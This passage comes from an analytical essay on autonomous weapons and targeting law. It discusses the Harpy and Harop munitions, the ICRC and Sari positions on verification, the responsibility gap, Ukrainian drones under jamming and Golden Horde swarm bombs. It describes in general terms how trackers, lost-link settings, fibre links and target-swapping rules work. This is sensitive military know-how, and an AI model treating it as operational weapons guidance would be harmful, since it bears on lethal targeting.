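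So before launching a Harpy, its users would have to know that only enemy radars in the area could match the library, and that destroying any of those radars would not cause excessive harm to nearby civilians. They would also have to allow for foreseeable changes over up to nine hours. Nobody could do this for a large populated region, and the ICRC concludes that a treaty should limit where and how people use such weapons. It wants autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature, only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and within limits on area, duration and number of strikes.

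Harpy meets the condition on targets, because the ICRC gives military radars as an example of objects that are military by nature. Whether it meets the other conditions depends on where and for how long its users fly it. It might meet them if it flew over open sea for an hour, but it would not if it flew beside a city all night.

If an attacker launches loitering weapons at several radars as part of one large operation against an air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that the attacker may weigh the civilian harm from each strike against that strike's contribution to the whole operation. A single radar may be worth little by itself, so this can justify more harm around it than its own value would. The operation must still have defined limits.

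### Sari's four parts of verification

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (August 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the ICRC has the timing wrong. Sari splits the duty to verify a target into four parts. The attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, decide the object's legal status, and confirm that the object about to be struck is the one these findings apply to. Sari calls the last part individuation.

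The argument depends on the claim that attackers must verify a particular object, not a class of objects. An operator can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Sari finds support in the treaty's phrase "the objectives to be attacked", in a 1958 draft that required attackers to make sure targets were "duly identified", and in military manuals. Under the Norwegian manual, for example, attackers who plan to strike a person are expected to find the right person. There is also supporting case law. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges refused to decide whether attacks were lawful based on the character of the zones where they took place, and looked instead at who was under fire in each incident.

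In the two Israeli weapons, different people or machines handle the four parts. Sari analyses Harpy but not Harop, so the right-hand column extends the analysis to Harop.

| Part of verification | Harpy | Harop with an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Planners before launch, then the radar seeker | Planners before launch, then the operator watching the camera |
| Assessing its reliability | Humans set the confidence a match needs, and software applies it | The operator judges the picture |
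| Deciding what the object is in law | Humans, before launch, for the whole class | Humans, for the particular object |
| Confirming the particular object | Software, after launch | The operator, after launch |

On this analysis, Harpy's users cannot finish verifying the target before launch, because there is not yet a target to confirm. Sari stresses, however, that the verification left to the machine is modest. Harpy recognises a hostile radar by its emission, the feature that defines the target class, and dives as soon as it has a match. Sari compares it with the SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael whose software learns what types of target look like. Sari imagines users sending it to search for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns. It would then have to rely on visual features as a proxy for military status, choose among several candidates and track a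 moving vehicle until impact. Each of these steps adds a point at which the weapon could make an error that no human would catch.

### Three objections and a reply

*Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari's shorter version for a military-law site at West Point, makes three objections to the ICRC's position. One concerns the line between technical tasks, which the ICRC allows machines to do, and legal determinations, which it reserves for humans. When Harpy's software compares a signal with the library and finds the match good enough, it gathers information and assesses how reliable that information is, both of which the law requires of an attacker. Sari doubts that anyone can say where the technical part ends.

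Sari also argues that the duty applies to a particular object, which the ICRC overlooks. If nobody can classify an object before the weapon has found it, attackers cannot have fully carried out the duty when they activate the weapon. Sari's remaining objection is that the ICRC contradicts itself. It rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance, and it wants attackers to keep collecting information during an attack. But if the attack starts at activation, someone or something must collect that information afterwards, and if the weapon picks its own targets, only the machine is there to do so.

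Together these objections imply that nobody could ever use an autonomous weapon lawfully, because humans would have to complete every legal determination before activation, and one of those determinations can be made only afterwards. A few scholars accept this conclusion. The ICRC does not, since it would ban only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest.

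The ICRC's best reply starts from a qualification that Sari's shorter piece leaves out. The ICRC rules out advance classification "except to some extent" for objects that are military by nature. An air-defence radar contributes to the enemy's military action regardless of place or time. A commander may therefore be able to establish that every source in a given area that could match the weapon's library during a given period is an enemy radar. To check this, the commander needs to know which other radars are in the area and how closely their signals resemble those in the library, but not which radar the weapon will hit. If every such source is an enemy radar, then so is whichever one Harpy finds, and the software only carries out a judgement that humans have already made.

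This also deals with the *Milošević* case, where judging by zones was a problem because civilians lived in them. The ICRC's limits on targets, area and time are then the conditions under which such a general statement can be reliable. The ICRC requires collecting information during the attack only as far as feasible, and it wants a human to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. A person using other sources can keep watch.

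The reply seems convincing on whether the target is military, but weaker on the harm to people nearby. A radar belongs to the target class wherever it goes, but its crew can park it in a field or beside a block of flats, and no statement about the class covers the difference in risk to those people. Sari argues that the rule on proportionality applies only once there is a specific target, since nobody can estimate the harm around an unknown place. The ICRC can avoid this difficulty only by insisting that the weapons be used in areas without civilians, which would exclude many of the places where air defences stand.

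Sari and the ICRC disagree less about Harpy than they seem to. Both would have humans define the target class, build the library and set the threshold, and both think those humans must follow the law. They disagree much more about future weapons. Sari thinks a machine could lawfully do all four parts if it verified targets well enough and the military benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians. The ICRC thinks no improvement in the machine would allow this.

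Sari's own standard can also count against Harpy. Sari says that if humans could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. A force with both weapons would then have to explain why it did not send a Harop. It might have good reasons. Cloud can hide a radar from a camera, the enemy may jam the link, and an IAI executive quoted by Watts and Bode describes targets that "blink" for only a few seconds at a time, which leaves an operator almost no time to look.

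### Three ways to design the weapon

If some legal duties arise only after launch, the attacker still has to fulfil them. Sari sees three ways to design for this.

The weapon can return control to a human before it strikes and send enough sensor data for the human to assess the target and its surroundings. Harop does roughly this. The handover takes time, and Sari regards that delay as close to self-defeating for a weapon whose users chose autonomy for speed. This objection seems too strong for a weapon that circles for hours, though not for one chasing a radar that transmits for seconds.

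Alternatively, the machine could assess proportionality itself, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that present systems are not sophisticated enough. A machine might estimate how many people are within 50 metres of a radar, but it would also have to judge the value of destroying that radar at that point in the campaign and how many deaths would be excessive.

In the third design, the weapon breaks off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. The software can be simpler because it does not have to weigh that risk against the military advantage. But damage to civilian property counts too, so the weapon would also have to spare a radar with a shed or a parked car nearby, and near towns it might hardly ever strike. Harpy would need another sensor to work this way. Even with a camera, it could protect only the people the camera detected, which excludes anyone indoors.

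### How a judgement made before launch ages

Sari cites a 2021 study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac that leaves open how long a judgement made at launch stays valid. A simple invented example shows the rough sizes involved.

Suppose the launching unit checks a search area and finds no civilians there, but civilians then enter independently at a constant average rate of 0.1 per hour, or one every ten hours. The chance that none has entered *t* hours after the check is e^(−0.1*t*).

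| Hours since the check | Chance that no civilian has entered |
|---|---|
| ½ | 95% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 6 | 55% |
| 9 | 41% |

After half an hour the commander can still be fairly confident that the area is empty. After six hours the chance that it is empty is only slightly better than even, and by the end of Harpy's endurance someone is more likely than not to have come, even though the area is nearly deserted.

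The rate also depends on the size of the area. If people are spread evenly, cutting the area to a quarter would lower the rate to 0.025 per hour and raise the chance that the area is still empty after six hours from 55% to 86%. If a treaty limited only time or only area, users could therefore compensate by increasing the other, for example by searching a wider area during a shorter flight.

The chance that someone has arrived unnoticed depends on the time since the last check. If a Harop's operator looks over the target's surroundings one minute before impact and sees everyone there, the chance that nobody arrives in the remaining minute is about 99.8%, however long the weapon has been in the air. With a Harpy that has no link, the relevant time is the whole flight, because the judgement was made at launch.

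The table's figures apply directly to the ICRC's condition that the area be free of civilians. They are not a forecast of deaths, because a civilian who enters a large search area will probably be nowhere near the radar that Harpy hits. The risk to any one person is therefore much smaller than the figures might suggest. An assessment of proportionality depends on who is close to the target.

Real arrivals are also less regular, so the average rate is of little use. A road that is empty at midnight may be busy at eight, and people fleeing a town come in hundreds, often because of the same fighting that brought the weapon there. A commander would do better to consider what could bring people into the area before the weapon's time runs out, and set that time accordingly.

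Other parts of the judgement go out of date at different rates. An enemy radar will almost certainly still be an enemy radar nine hours later, whereas a lorry that soldiers borrowed in the morning may be back in civilian use by the afternoon. A ceasefire that takes effect while the weapon is circling can invalidate the whole judgement at once.

### Is there anyone to blame?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 article *Killer Robots* gave the best-known argument that autonomous weapons leave a responsibility gap. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It does so for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, and not because of a malfunction.

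Sparrow considers who might be responsible for the deaths. The programmers built a machine that learns and chooses for itself, and they may have warned its users that it could choose badly. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander sent the machine into battle but did not determine its choice, so blaming the commander seems unfair too. The machine cannot be responsible either, because it cannot be punished. Sparrow thinks that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that using such a weapon is wrong.

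Some critics deny that the machine's choices are its own. In Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024), the philosopher Erich Riesen says that such weapons follow rules they cannot disobey, and that humans and their software supply the morals. T.X. Hammes of the National Defense University adds that a human is always involved from the beginning, designing the weapon and setting its parameters. This argument works well for weapons with fixed rules, but less well for Sparrow's example, in which learning has taken the machine beyond what its makers specified.

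Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), question whether someone must be to blame for every death. They think it matters more whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, especially to civilians, and they want public regulation of its design and manufacture. On this view, a death can be a tragedy and nobody's fault, as when a carefully made machine fails in a way its makers had good reason to think extremely rare. That seems right, but it makes a great deal depend on whoever decides how much risk is acceptable, and the people who bear the risk usually have no say in that decision.

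Sparrow's responsibility gap does not apply to Harpy. Its software compares signals with a library that humans wrote, so anyone with the library and a recording of the signals could work out what the weapon would do. If it strikes the wrong thing, a human choice should explain the error. An analyst may have added a signal that a civilian radar shares, an officer may have set the threshold too low, or a commander may have included a town in the search area or let the weapon circle until morning. Each could have known the risk. If they all took reasonable care and the weapon still killed a family driving past, there may be nobody to blame, as can also happen with an artillery shell.

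A weapon whose software kept learning after launch would come closer to Sparrow's case. The ICRC would ban any weapon whose effects its users cannot understand, predict and explain, partly because using it would amount to firing blind.

For Harpy, proving who was at fault is likely to be the harder problem. A Storm Shadow's mission file identifies the building, while a Harpy's contains an area, a time limit and a library that its owner has strong reasons to keep secret. The Harpy also destroys itself in the attack, so unless it has a link and someone recorded the data, nobody can establish afterwards which signal it matched or how close the match was. A Harop's operator has seen the target, and if the control shelter keeps the video, investigators can see it too.

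## Drones in the war in Ukraine under jamming

A Harop's operator can call off an attack only while the link to the weapon works. In Ukraine, links fail every day because both armies jam them. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the pilot's commands or navigation satellite signals. Some designers have responded by fitting software that finishes the attack without a pilot. Others replace the radio with an optical fibre, which radio noise cannot affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact.

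### How the Shahed acquired a camera and a modem

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia now builds as the Geran-2. The original version had no control link to jam. According to the newsletter The Observation Post, it followed a preset GPS route to a fixed coordinate, where its 50-kilogram warhead exploded, and Russia has used it against Ukrainian infrastructure since September 2022. Like Storm Shadow, it had a specific target that nobody could change after launch. A Shahed flies at only about 180 kilometres an hour, so it takes more than three hours to reach a power station 600 kilometres away. The launch decision therefore has to stay valid for far longer than it does for a Storm Shadow, which flies for about twelve minutes.

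Ukrainian jammers could still disrupt the Shahed's satellite navigation, and a drone that has lost its position can come down away from its target. Russia responded with better antennas, and then with ways of finding the target without satellites. On 19 June 2025 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov, known as Flash, published photographs of a wreck with a camera, a vision module and a radio modem. UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor* reports that the modem let Russian operators steer the drone by hand from up to 150 kilometres away.

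Eight days later, Ukrainian military intelligence published its examination of a Shahed from what it calls the MS series. The drone had an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for processing video with AI. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025) says the computer can compare the camera's images with preloaded models to aim at a target or select one. Within a month, investigators had found some Shaheds that people could redirect in flight and others that might find a target with nobody watching.

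The drone's parts show what it could do, but not what Russia has programmed it to do. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), an entry in the intelligence service's parts catalogue, identifies the computer as a developer kit, a product for engineers building prototypes. The examination does not establish the claim by a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, in OODA Loop's *Russia Allegedly Field-Testing Deadly Next-Gen AI Drone Powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, that the drone selects the highest-value target by itself. It describes a drone that recognises predefined targets. If the loaded model shows one particular transformer yard, the drone does roughly what Storm Shadow's image matching does. If the model covers transformer yards or lorries in general, it is a target profile, and the drone is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition.

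### The last stretch of a small drone's flight

Most attack drones at the front are much smaller. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles that show the picture from its nose camera. It carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive and destroys itself in the attack. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, the former Slovak officer Jajcay (2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in Donbas, where the unreliable radio link was by far the greatest obstacle.

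The link often fails near the ground even without jamming, because trees, buildings and hills come between the drone and a pilot up to 10 kilometres away. Jajcay's team sometimes flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it there after they lost control. This might work against a large building, but it would rarely work against a target as small as a doorway.

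Software can fly the last part of a drone's route once the pilot has selected a target. The New York Times magazine report *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (31 December 2025) describes Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot flies as usual until the drone nears its target, then puts a cursor over the target and selects "pixel lock", and the module flies the rest of the way. Trackers of this general kind store the patch of the image that the pilot has marked. In each new frame, the software searches near the patch's last position for the area that most resembles it, and steers the drone to keep that area in the centre of the picture.

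The software does not need to classify the target to do any of this. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* makes this point about the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone with a similar function. After the operator has locked on, the Molniya's software follows a moving object that stands out from its background and continues the attack if the link fails, but it does not distinguish armoured vehicles from other vehicles. Such a tracker would follow an ambulance as readily as a tank, and it might switch to the wrong vehicle if a second one crossed in front of the first.

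The New York Times describes one such strike. A Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, and a navigator, Bober, were attacking warehouses at Borysivka, near the Russian border, where a surveillance drone had spotted signs of an enemy drone team. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary FPV drones. Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The two men checked the camera image against a map, agreed on the building, and Lipa flipped a switch. The drone lost its connection during the descent but kept going and exploded against an outer wall, though nobody could tell whether it had hurt any soldiers.

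Once the connection failed, Lipa could not steer the Bumblebee away, give it another target or see its camera feed. A second drone was filming the building, so if a child had walked out of the warehouse, the crew might well have seen it on that drone's video and been unable to do anything.

Losing the link matters less if it happens late. The table assumes a drone flying at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour) and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second. The first two rows are invented examples, and the others use the maximum lock distances that The New York Times gives for early and recent versions of Underdog.

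| Where the pilot loses control | Distance left | Time left | How far a pedestrian can walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the tops of 15-metre trees, in a 30-degree dive | 30 m | 1 s | under 2 m |
| At the edge of a jammer's reach | 300 m | 12 s | 17 m |
| At the early maximum lock distance | 400 m | 16 s | 22 m |
| At the maximum lock distance in 2025 | 2,000 m | 80 s | 112 m |

A pilot who loses the link behind the trees loses almost no control, since nobody could react in one second anyway. At 2,000 metres, the drone flies unsupervised four times as long as the Brimstone in the earlier example, though over a much shorter distance.

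Locking on from farther away also gives the pilot a poorer view of the target. With a camera 1,920 pixels wide, a 90-degree field of view and no zoom, a five-metre car is about 12 pixels long at 400 metres and only 2 or 3 at 2,000 metres. Underdog enlarges the picture for the pilot, but this adds no detail, so at long range the pilot needs a better lens or another drone's pictures to identify the vehicle. The detail needed to tell a soldier from a farmer appears on screen only in the last few seconds of the approach, when the link is most likely to fail.

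A pilot can overrule the software as long as the link works. In a field test that a New York Times reporter attended, a test pilot repeatedly locked an unarmed drone onto a moving car, waited until it was almost at the windshield and took back control in time to miss. A pilot loses the ability to change the mission only when a jammer or the terrain cuts the link, and cannot know in advance when that will happen.

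### What happens to hit rates

Jajcay kept statistics on the team's sorties that are unusually detailed for this war. The drone reached the right target and exploded in 43 percent of sorties. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent, Ukrainian jammers about 3 percent, and interference from other drones at least another 3 percent. In about 10 percent, the drone hit the target but the warhead did not go off. Including missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent.

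These figures come from one team in one sector in 2024 and 2025, but they allow a rough estimate of how much terminal guidance could help. If software rescued every sortie that jamming had stopped, and those sorties then succeeded as often as the rest, the hit rate would rise from 43 percent to about 62 percent (43 out of 69). The real gain from countering jamming would be smaller, because some drones lose the link before the pilot has found the target, but software also corrects some ordinary piloting errors in the final dive.

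Published estimates of the benefit are higher. Kirichenko (2025), a commentator on the war, writes that AI has raised the accuracy of FPV strikes from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. An unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same lower range for manually flown drones in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, so the two estimates may not be independent. If one warhead in ten still fails, a true success rate of 80 percent would mean that all other problems combined cause only one sortie in ten to fail. The figure is easier to believe if it counts drones that reach the target, whether or not they explode.

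CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That cannot be true for a team that already hits 43 percent of the time, since tripling that rate would exceed 100 percent. It could be true for novices, for the most heavily jammed places, or for a count that includes declined missions. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, makes the safest version of the claim, reporting only that simple aiming software raised hit rates against moving vehicles and entrenched positions. A fair test would send drones with and without the software against similar targets on the same days, but no army appears to have published one.

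Manufacturers' figures mostly do not show how often the weapons hit their targets. Bumblebee's makers reported more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 in a pamphlet, but that figure counts flights rather than hits. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of that year and posted a list of early successes, but not of failures. The field test took place in daylight, with a single slow car on an open road and no other traffic for the tracker to confuse it with. Ukrainian technicians who use such weapons told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than a skilled pilot.

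The same caution applies to Russian claims. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that developers of the Tyuvik drone described it as striking autonomously after an operator had chosen the target. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in video of the Russian Lancet hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones fitted a human pilot better than software guidance, which the hits had at first seemed to show.

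The technology has nevertheless spread quickly since Jajcay left. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) writes that small quadcopters were the first to receive AI guidance on a large scale, in 2025, and that longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, describes drones such as the American-developed Hornet, which fly 30 to 200 kilometres and home in on their targets semi-autonomously. It cites analysts who put the number of strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 at 130, but this count does not give a hit rate.

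### Keeping the pilot in control with a cable

The other way to counter jamming is to control the drone through a bare glass fibre that unwinds behind it from a spool. The fibre carries commands to the drone and video back. Jammers cannot interfere with this link, and the drone emits no radio signal for the enemy to detect. It can also fly low along a trench or into a shed without losing the connection. A team commander quoted by the Kyiv Independent likes to send such drones into hangars to look for targets and strike them immediately.

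The fibre link is a large advantage under the law of targeting because the pilot has a clear picture in the last seconds, when it is most informative, and can still turn away. A fibre drone can also land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle. A weapon that waited like this without a link would be much like a mine. With the fibre, a person can look at each vehicle before deciding whether to attack it, though the army has to assign someone to keep watch.

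Optical fibre adds weight and expense to a drone and limits its range. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), the spool weighs more than a kilogram, which is a lot for a drone whose explosive charge may weigh 1.5 kilograms. Most Ukrainian units flew their fibre drones 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, and some were attempting 40 to 50. Kostiuk and colleagues say that the added weight makes the drones slower and harder to control. Jajcay, who had no personal experience of them, heard from other pilots that a fibre drone cannot circle a target or double back without risking a tangle. That limits what a pilot can do after breaking off an attack. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* found weight and tangling less of a problem than expected.

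The fibre-optic link is harder to break but can still fail. Soldiers told Ukrainska Pravda about spools that did not unwind properly and drones that crashed for no obvious reason. Fibre has also become expensive, which raises the cost of keeping a human in control of a drone. A 50-kilometre spool that used to cost about $300 now costs about $2,500, the Kyiv Independent reports, while a complete radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* attributes the shortage to the construction of AI data centres.

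Estimates of the share of drones that use fibre vary widely. In January 2026 a Ukrainian officer put it at no more than 15 percent of all drones along the front. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that by September the National Guard used fibre for 70 percent of its drones, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is one part of Ukraine's forces, and the Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine as far less reliant on fibre than Russia, so the 70 percent figure probably does not apply to the whole front.

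Even a single type of drone may resist jamming with either software or fibre. CSIS presented the Molniya's software as a way to resist jamming without a heavy cable, and reported that every mass-produced version had it. In November 2026, however, Beskrestnov said that Russia had stepped up its use of Molniyas on fibre, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). Whether a Molniya's operator can still intervene in the last few seconds therefore depends on which version the unit received.

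### V2U, a drone without a link

The Russian V2U is the strongest candidate for a drone in this war that selects its own targets. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms about 40 to 60 kilometres. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes how it may navigate without satellites, by comparing its camera view with images stored on a 128-gigabyte drive. A downward-facing laser sensor may add terrain matching, which Storm Shadow does with radar. Ukrainian intelligence says that the drone can also search for and select targets using AI.

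Early V2Us did not depend on this. They had mobile network modems, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that an operator could take manual control through a Ukrainian SIM card. CSIS found that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had these modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. CSIS concludes from this and the drone's behaviour that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous system in combat.

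The missing modem is good evidence that an operator cannot change a V2U's mission after launch, but it does not show that the drone selects its own targets. Operators could not change an early Shahed's mission after launch either, and that drone did not choose anything. Showing that a V2U selects its own targets also requires knowing what software it runs and what that software does with its results. CSIS says the drone reportedly uses YOLOv5, a widely available neural network that finds objects in images. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* more cautiously says that the hardware could detect and attack Ukrainian forces if Russia has trained the models well enough.

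The most alarming incident happened in May 2025, when, according to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled above them and attacked together. CSIS treats this as autonomous target selection by a group. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have ordered the change of target. A recording of the drones' communications, or the software from one of the wrecks, might show whether a person chose the target.

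The New York Times wrote at the end of 2025 that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a combat mission. CSIS's assessment of the V2U suggests otherwise. At least some late V2Us probably find targets by themselves, though the public evidence does not show how well they do so or how they treat objects that merely look like military vehicles. CSIS's description of visual recognition suggests that the target profile might include any vehicle or any person. If it does, the drone would fall well outside the limits that the ICRC wants.

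### What a drone should do when its link fails

What a drone does when it loses its link is a mission parameter, because somebody decides it before launch, even if only by leaving out the parts that would let it do anything else. According to Jajcay, ordinary FPV drones have no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, so they fell out of the sky when their operators' own side jammed them.

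| Response to a lost link | What it requires | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to the marked target | Software that can follow the target | People who arrive after the pilot has marked it |
| Return to the launch point | Navigation without the link, and enough battery | A live charge near the pilots, and a route that reveals their position |
| Climb or circle and wait | Stable flight, and enough battery | A crash in an unplanned place if the link stays down |
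| Destroy itself | A working fuse and empty ground below | Fragments falling on people nobody can see |
| Fall (no setting at all) | Nothing | An unexploded charge where nobody chose to leave it |

Stopping is therefore not always safe, and the best response also depends on why the drone lost its link. If it has dropped behind a row of trees, climbing for a few seconds may restore the link. If it has flown into a jammer's range, waiting there only drains the battery, and flying back the way it came would be better.

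Military designers have a strong reason to prefer that a drone continue its attack after losing its link. If it breaks off whenever the link is lost, the enemy can stop it by jamming, without knowing any code. Strategic Air Command feared that spies might steal the power to disable its missiles in flight, but anyone with a jammer could stop such a drone. The law does not oblige an attacker to give the enemy a way to stop lawful attacks.

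No general rule of IHL prescribes a correct setting for when the link fails. The precautions required depend mainly on whether a human has already picked the target. If the link fails before the pilot has marked anything, a drone that continues and attacks must find its own target. The people who launched it then need to have judged a whole target class and area in advance, as with a Harpy, which few FPV crews could do near a village. The United States has a rule on lost communications that draws much the same distinction.

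If the link fails after the pilot has marked a target, continuing the attack can be lawful. As with a fire-and-forget Brimstone, the pilot must take precautions before locking on. Pilots at the front must expect the link to fail. If the link lasts to the end of only two attacks in three, being able to abort removes at most two-thirds of the risk to people who arrive after the target is marked. A pilot should therefore mark a target only if the attack would be acceptable with no further chance to stop it.

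That condition is easy to meet for an artillery piece in an empty field 100 metres away, but much harder for a van on a public road at 2,000 metres. For the van, the pilot could fly closer before locking, use a fibre drone, or set the drone to break off if it loses the link. Some crews will object to these options because they might lose the target. A sortie costs about $500 according to Jajcay, so the price of the drone is a poor reason to continue a doubtful attack, though the value of the target may be a better one.

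Another reason to keep the pilot's view for as long as possible is that the law forbids attacking soldiers who are trying to surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Most of the sorties Jajcay flew were second strikes on targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit, and some of the soldiers there may have been in one of these situations. A pilot with a working video feed might notice this, but a tracker that follows a patch of pixels would not detect it.

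### Who answers for the unsupervised seconds

Sparrow's responsibility gap hardly arises with pixel lock, because a pilot has picked the target and knows that the software will only follow it. The pilot is responsible for that choice and for how carefully they made it, but not for failing to stop the drone after losing the link.

Commanders are responsible for the conditions under which crews may use the lock, including the maximum distance and whether it is allowed in towns. They are also responsible for sending crews to fly where the link is bound to fail. Jajcay's superiors sometimes insisted on sorties when enemy jammers were almost certainly on, and with terminal guidance such sorties could produce strikes nobody can call off. Manufacturers are responsible for telling users how the tracker fails. If a company knows that its software sometimes jumps from one vehicle to another in traffic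 but advertises only its tests on an empty road, the pilot cannot meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition of understanding what the system may do.

A V2U without a modem has no pilot, so responsibility falls on the people who prepared and launched it, as with Harpy. But they have probably chosen a target class that is much easier to confuse with civilian objects than a radar signal is.

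An inquiry would need to reconstruct the last seconds of an attack, and the drone's design affects whether it can. A fibre-optic drone can send video to the pilot until impact, so a recording of that video can show the whole attack. With a radio drone, the pilot's recording stops when the link fails, so it misses the part investigators most need. At Borysivka, a second drone happened to supply the missing footage. Otherwise, the evidence is whatever survives in the wreck, which usually lies on the enemy's side of the front.

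## Golden Horde: bombs that change targets among themselves

When seven V2Us left their route together in May 2025, outsiders could not tell whether software or a person had redirected them. Four years earlier, the US Air Force had tested a similar system, Golden Horde, and it published a fair amount about how the system worked. Golden Horde's small bombs could swap targets in flight under preloaded rules. Colonel Garry Haase, who ran the munitions branch of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), said in 2020 that people often asked about "Terminator" films. He answered that these bombs follow predetermined rules, unlike a weapon that makes its own decisions using artificial intelligence.

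### What planners load before take-off

The Small Diameter Bomb weighs about 110 kilograms and has no engine. After release it unfolds a pair of wings and glides to its target. According to AFRL (2021), contractors for Golden Horde added a radio, a processor loaded with algorithms for cooperation, and a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers.

The algorithms use "play calling", a term from American football. A play is a set behaviour for the whole group that the software can switch on or off when predefined conditions are met. A play might make two bombs arrive at the same moment, steer the group around a newly detected threat, or send spare bombs to a different target. The playbook contains the plays that planners allow for a mission. Playbooks proved difficult to write. In September 2020, more than a year into development, the Air Force was still working out how to create them for real weapons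 and targets, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

Planners also load "rules of engagement". For soldiers, these are orders about when they may use force, which they have to interpret. In Golden Horde, the term means software constraints. AFRL's fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum* (2022) explains that these define which actions the weapons may take and what should happen if no acceptable option is available.

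Norma Taylor, the programme manager, explained in Defense News' *US Air Force gears up for first flight test of Golden Horde* that planners draw an engagement zone and list the known targets inside it. If they suspect others, they also set priorities, so that a bomb that finds a more important target in the zone has, in her words, "permission to change your assignment". Operators must also specify where the bombs can't engage. A hospital inside the zone would presumably need its own no-strike area, because a seeker that picks up only GPS jammers can't detect one.

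### One change of target, step by step

Defense News describes a pilot who releases four bombs at a target. On the way, one bomb's sensor detects a higher-priority target nearby. Two bombs divert to it and the other two carry out the original strike.

Judging from AFRL's descriptions, the change must involve roughly these steps. The bomb that detected the new target radios its position to the other three. The software checks that the target is inside the engagement zone, that it outranks the old one, and that the playbook contains a play for this situation. It then selects two bombs to divert, presumably ones that can still glide that far, since a bomb without an engine cannot regain the height it loses in a turn. Finally, the processor passes the new coordinates to those two bombs' navigation systems, and the bombs turn.

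A successful strike can also trigger a change of target. DSIAC's *The Air Force Wants to Unleash a Robotic “Golden Horde” on Adversaries* (2019) gives the example of three missiles heading for one target. If the first destroys it, the other two consult a list of alternates. This requires some way to establish that the target has been destroyed. A missile's radio goes silent whether the missile hits, misses or is shot down, so silence alone would be a poor reason to switch targets.

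### Three flight tests

On 15 December 2020, an F-16 from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida released two of the modified bombs. The bombs made radio contact with each other, and their seekers detected a GPS jammer, which TWZ's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun* describes as one of several potential targets on the test range. The jammer was not the top priority under the loaded rules, so the software picked out the two highest-ranking targets.

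The bombs hit neither. AFRL blames an "improper weapon software load", which kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation systems. Both bombs came down on a failsafe location. A failsafe only helps with this kind of fault. If the mistake had been in the priorities or the boundaries of the zone, the bombs would have followed the wrong rules, and nothing would have sent them to the failsafe location.

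AFRL's team fixed the fault, checked the new software in simulations that included the real hardware, and released four bombs on 19 February 2021. This time the test included a pop-up target, which appears during the mission. AFRL reported that the software assigned the bombs to several targets and that they struck in a synchronised attack.

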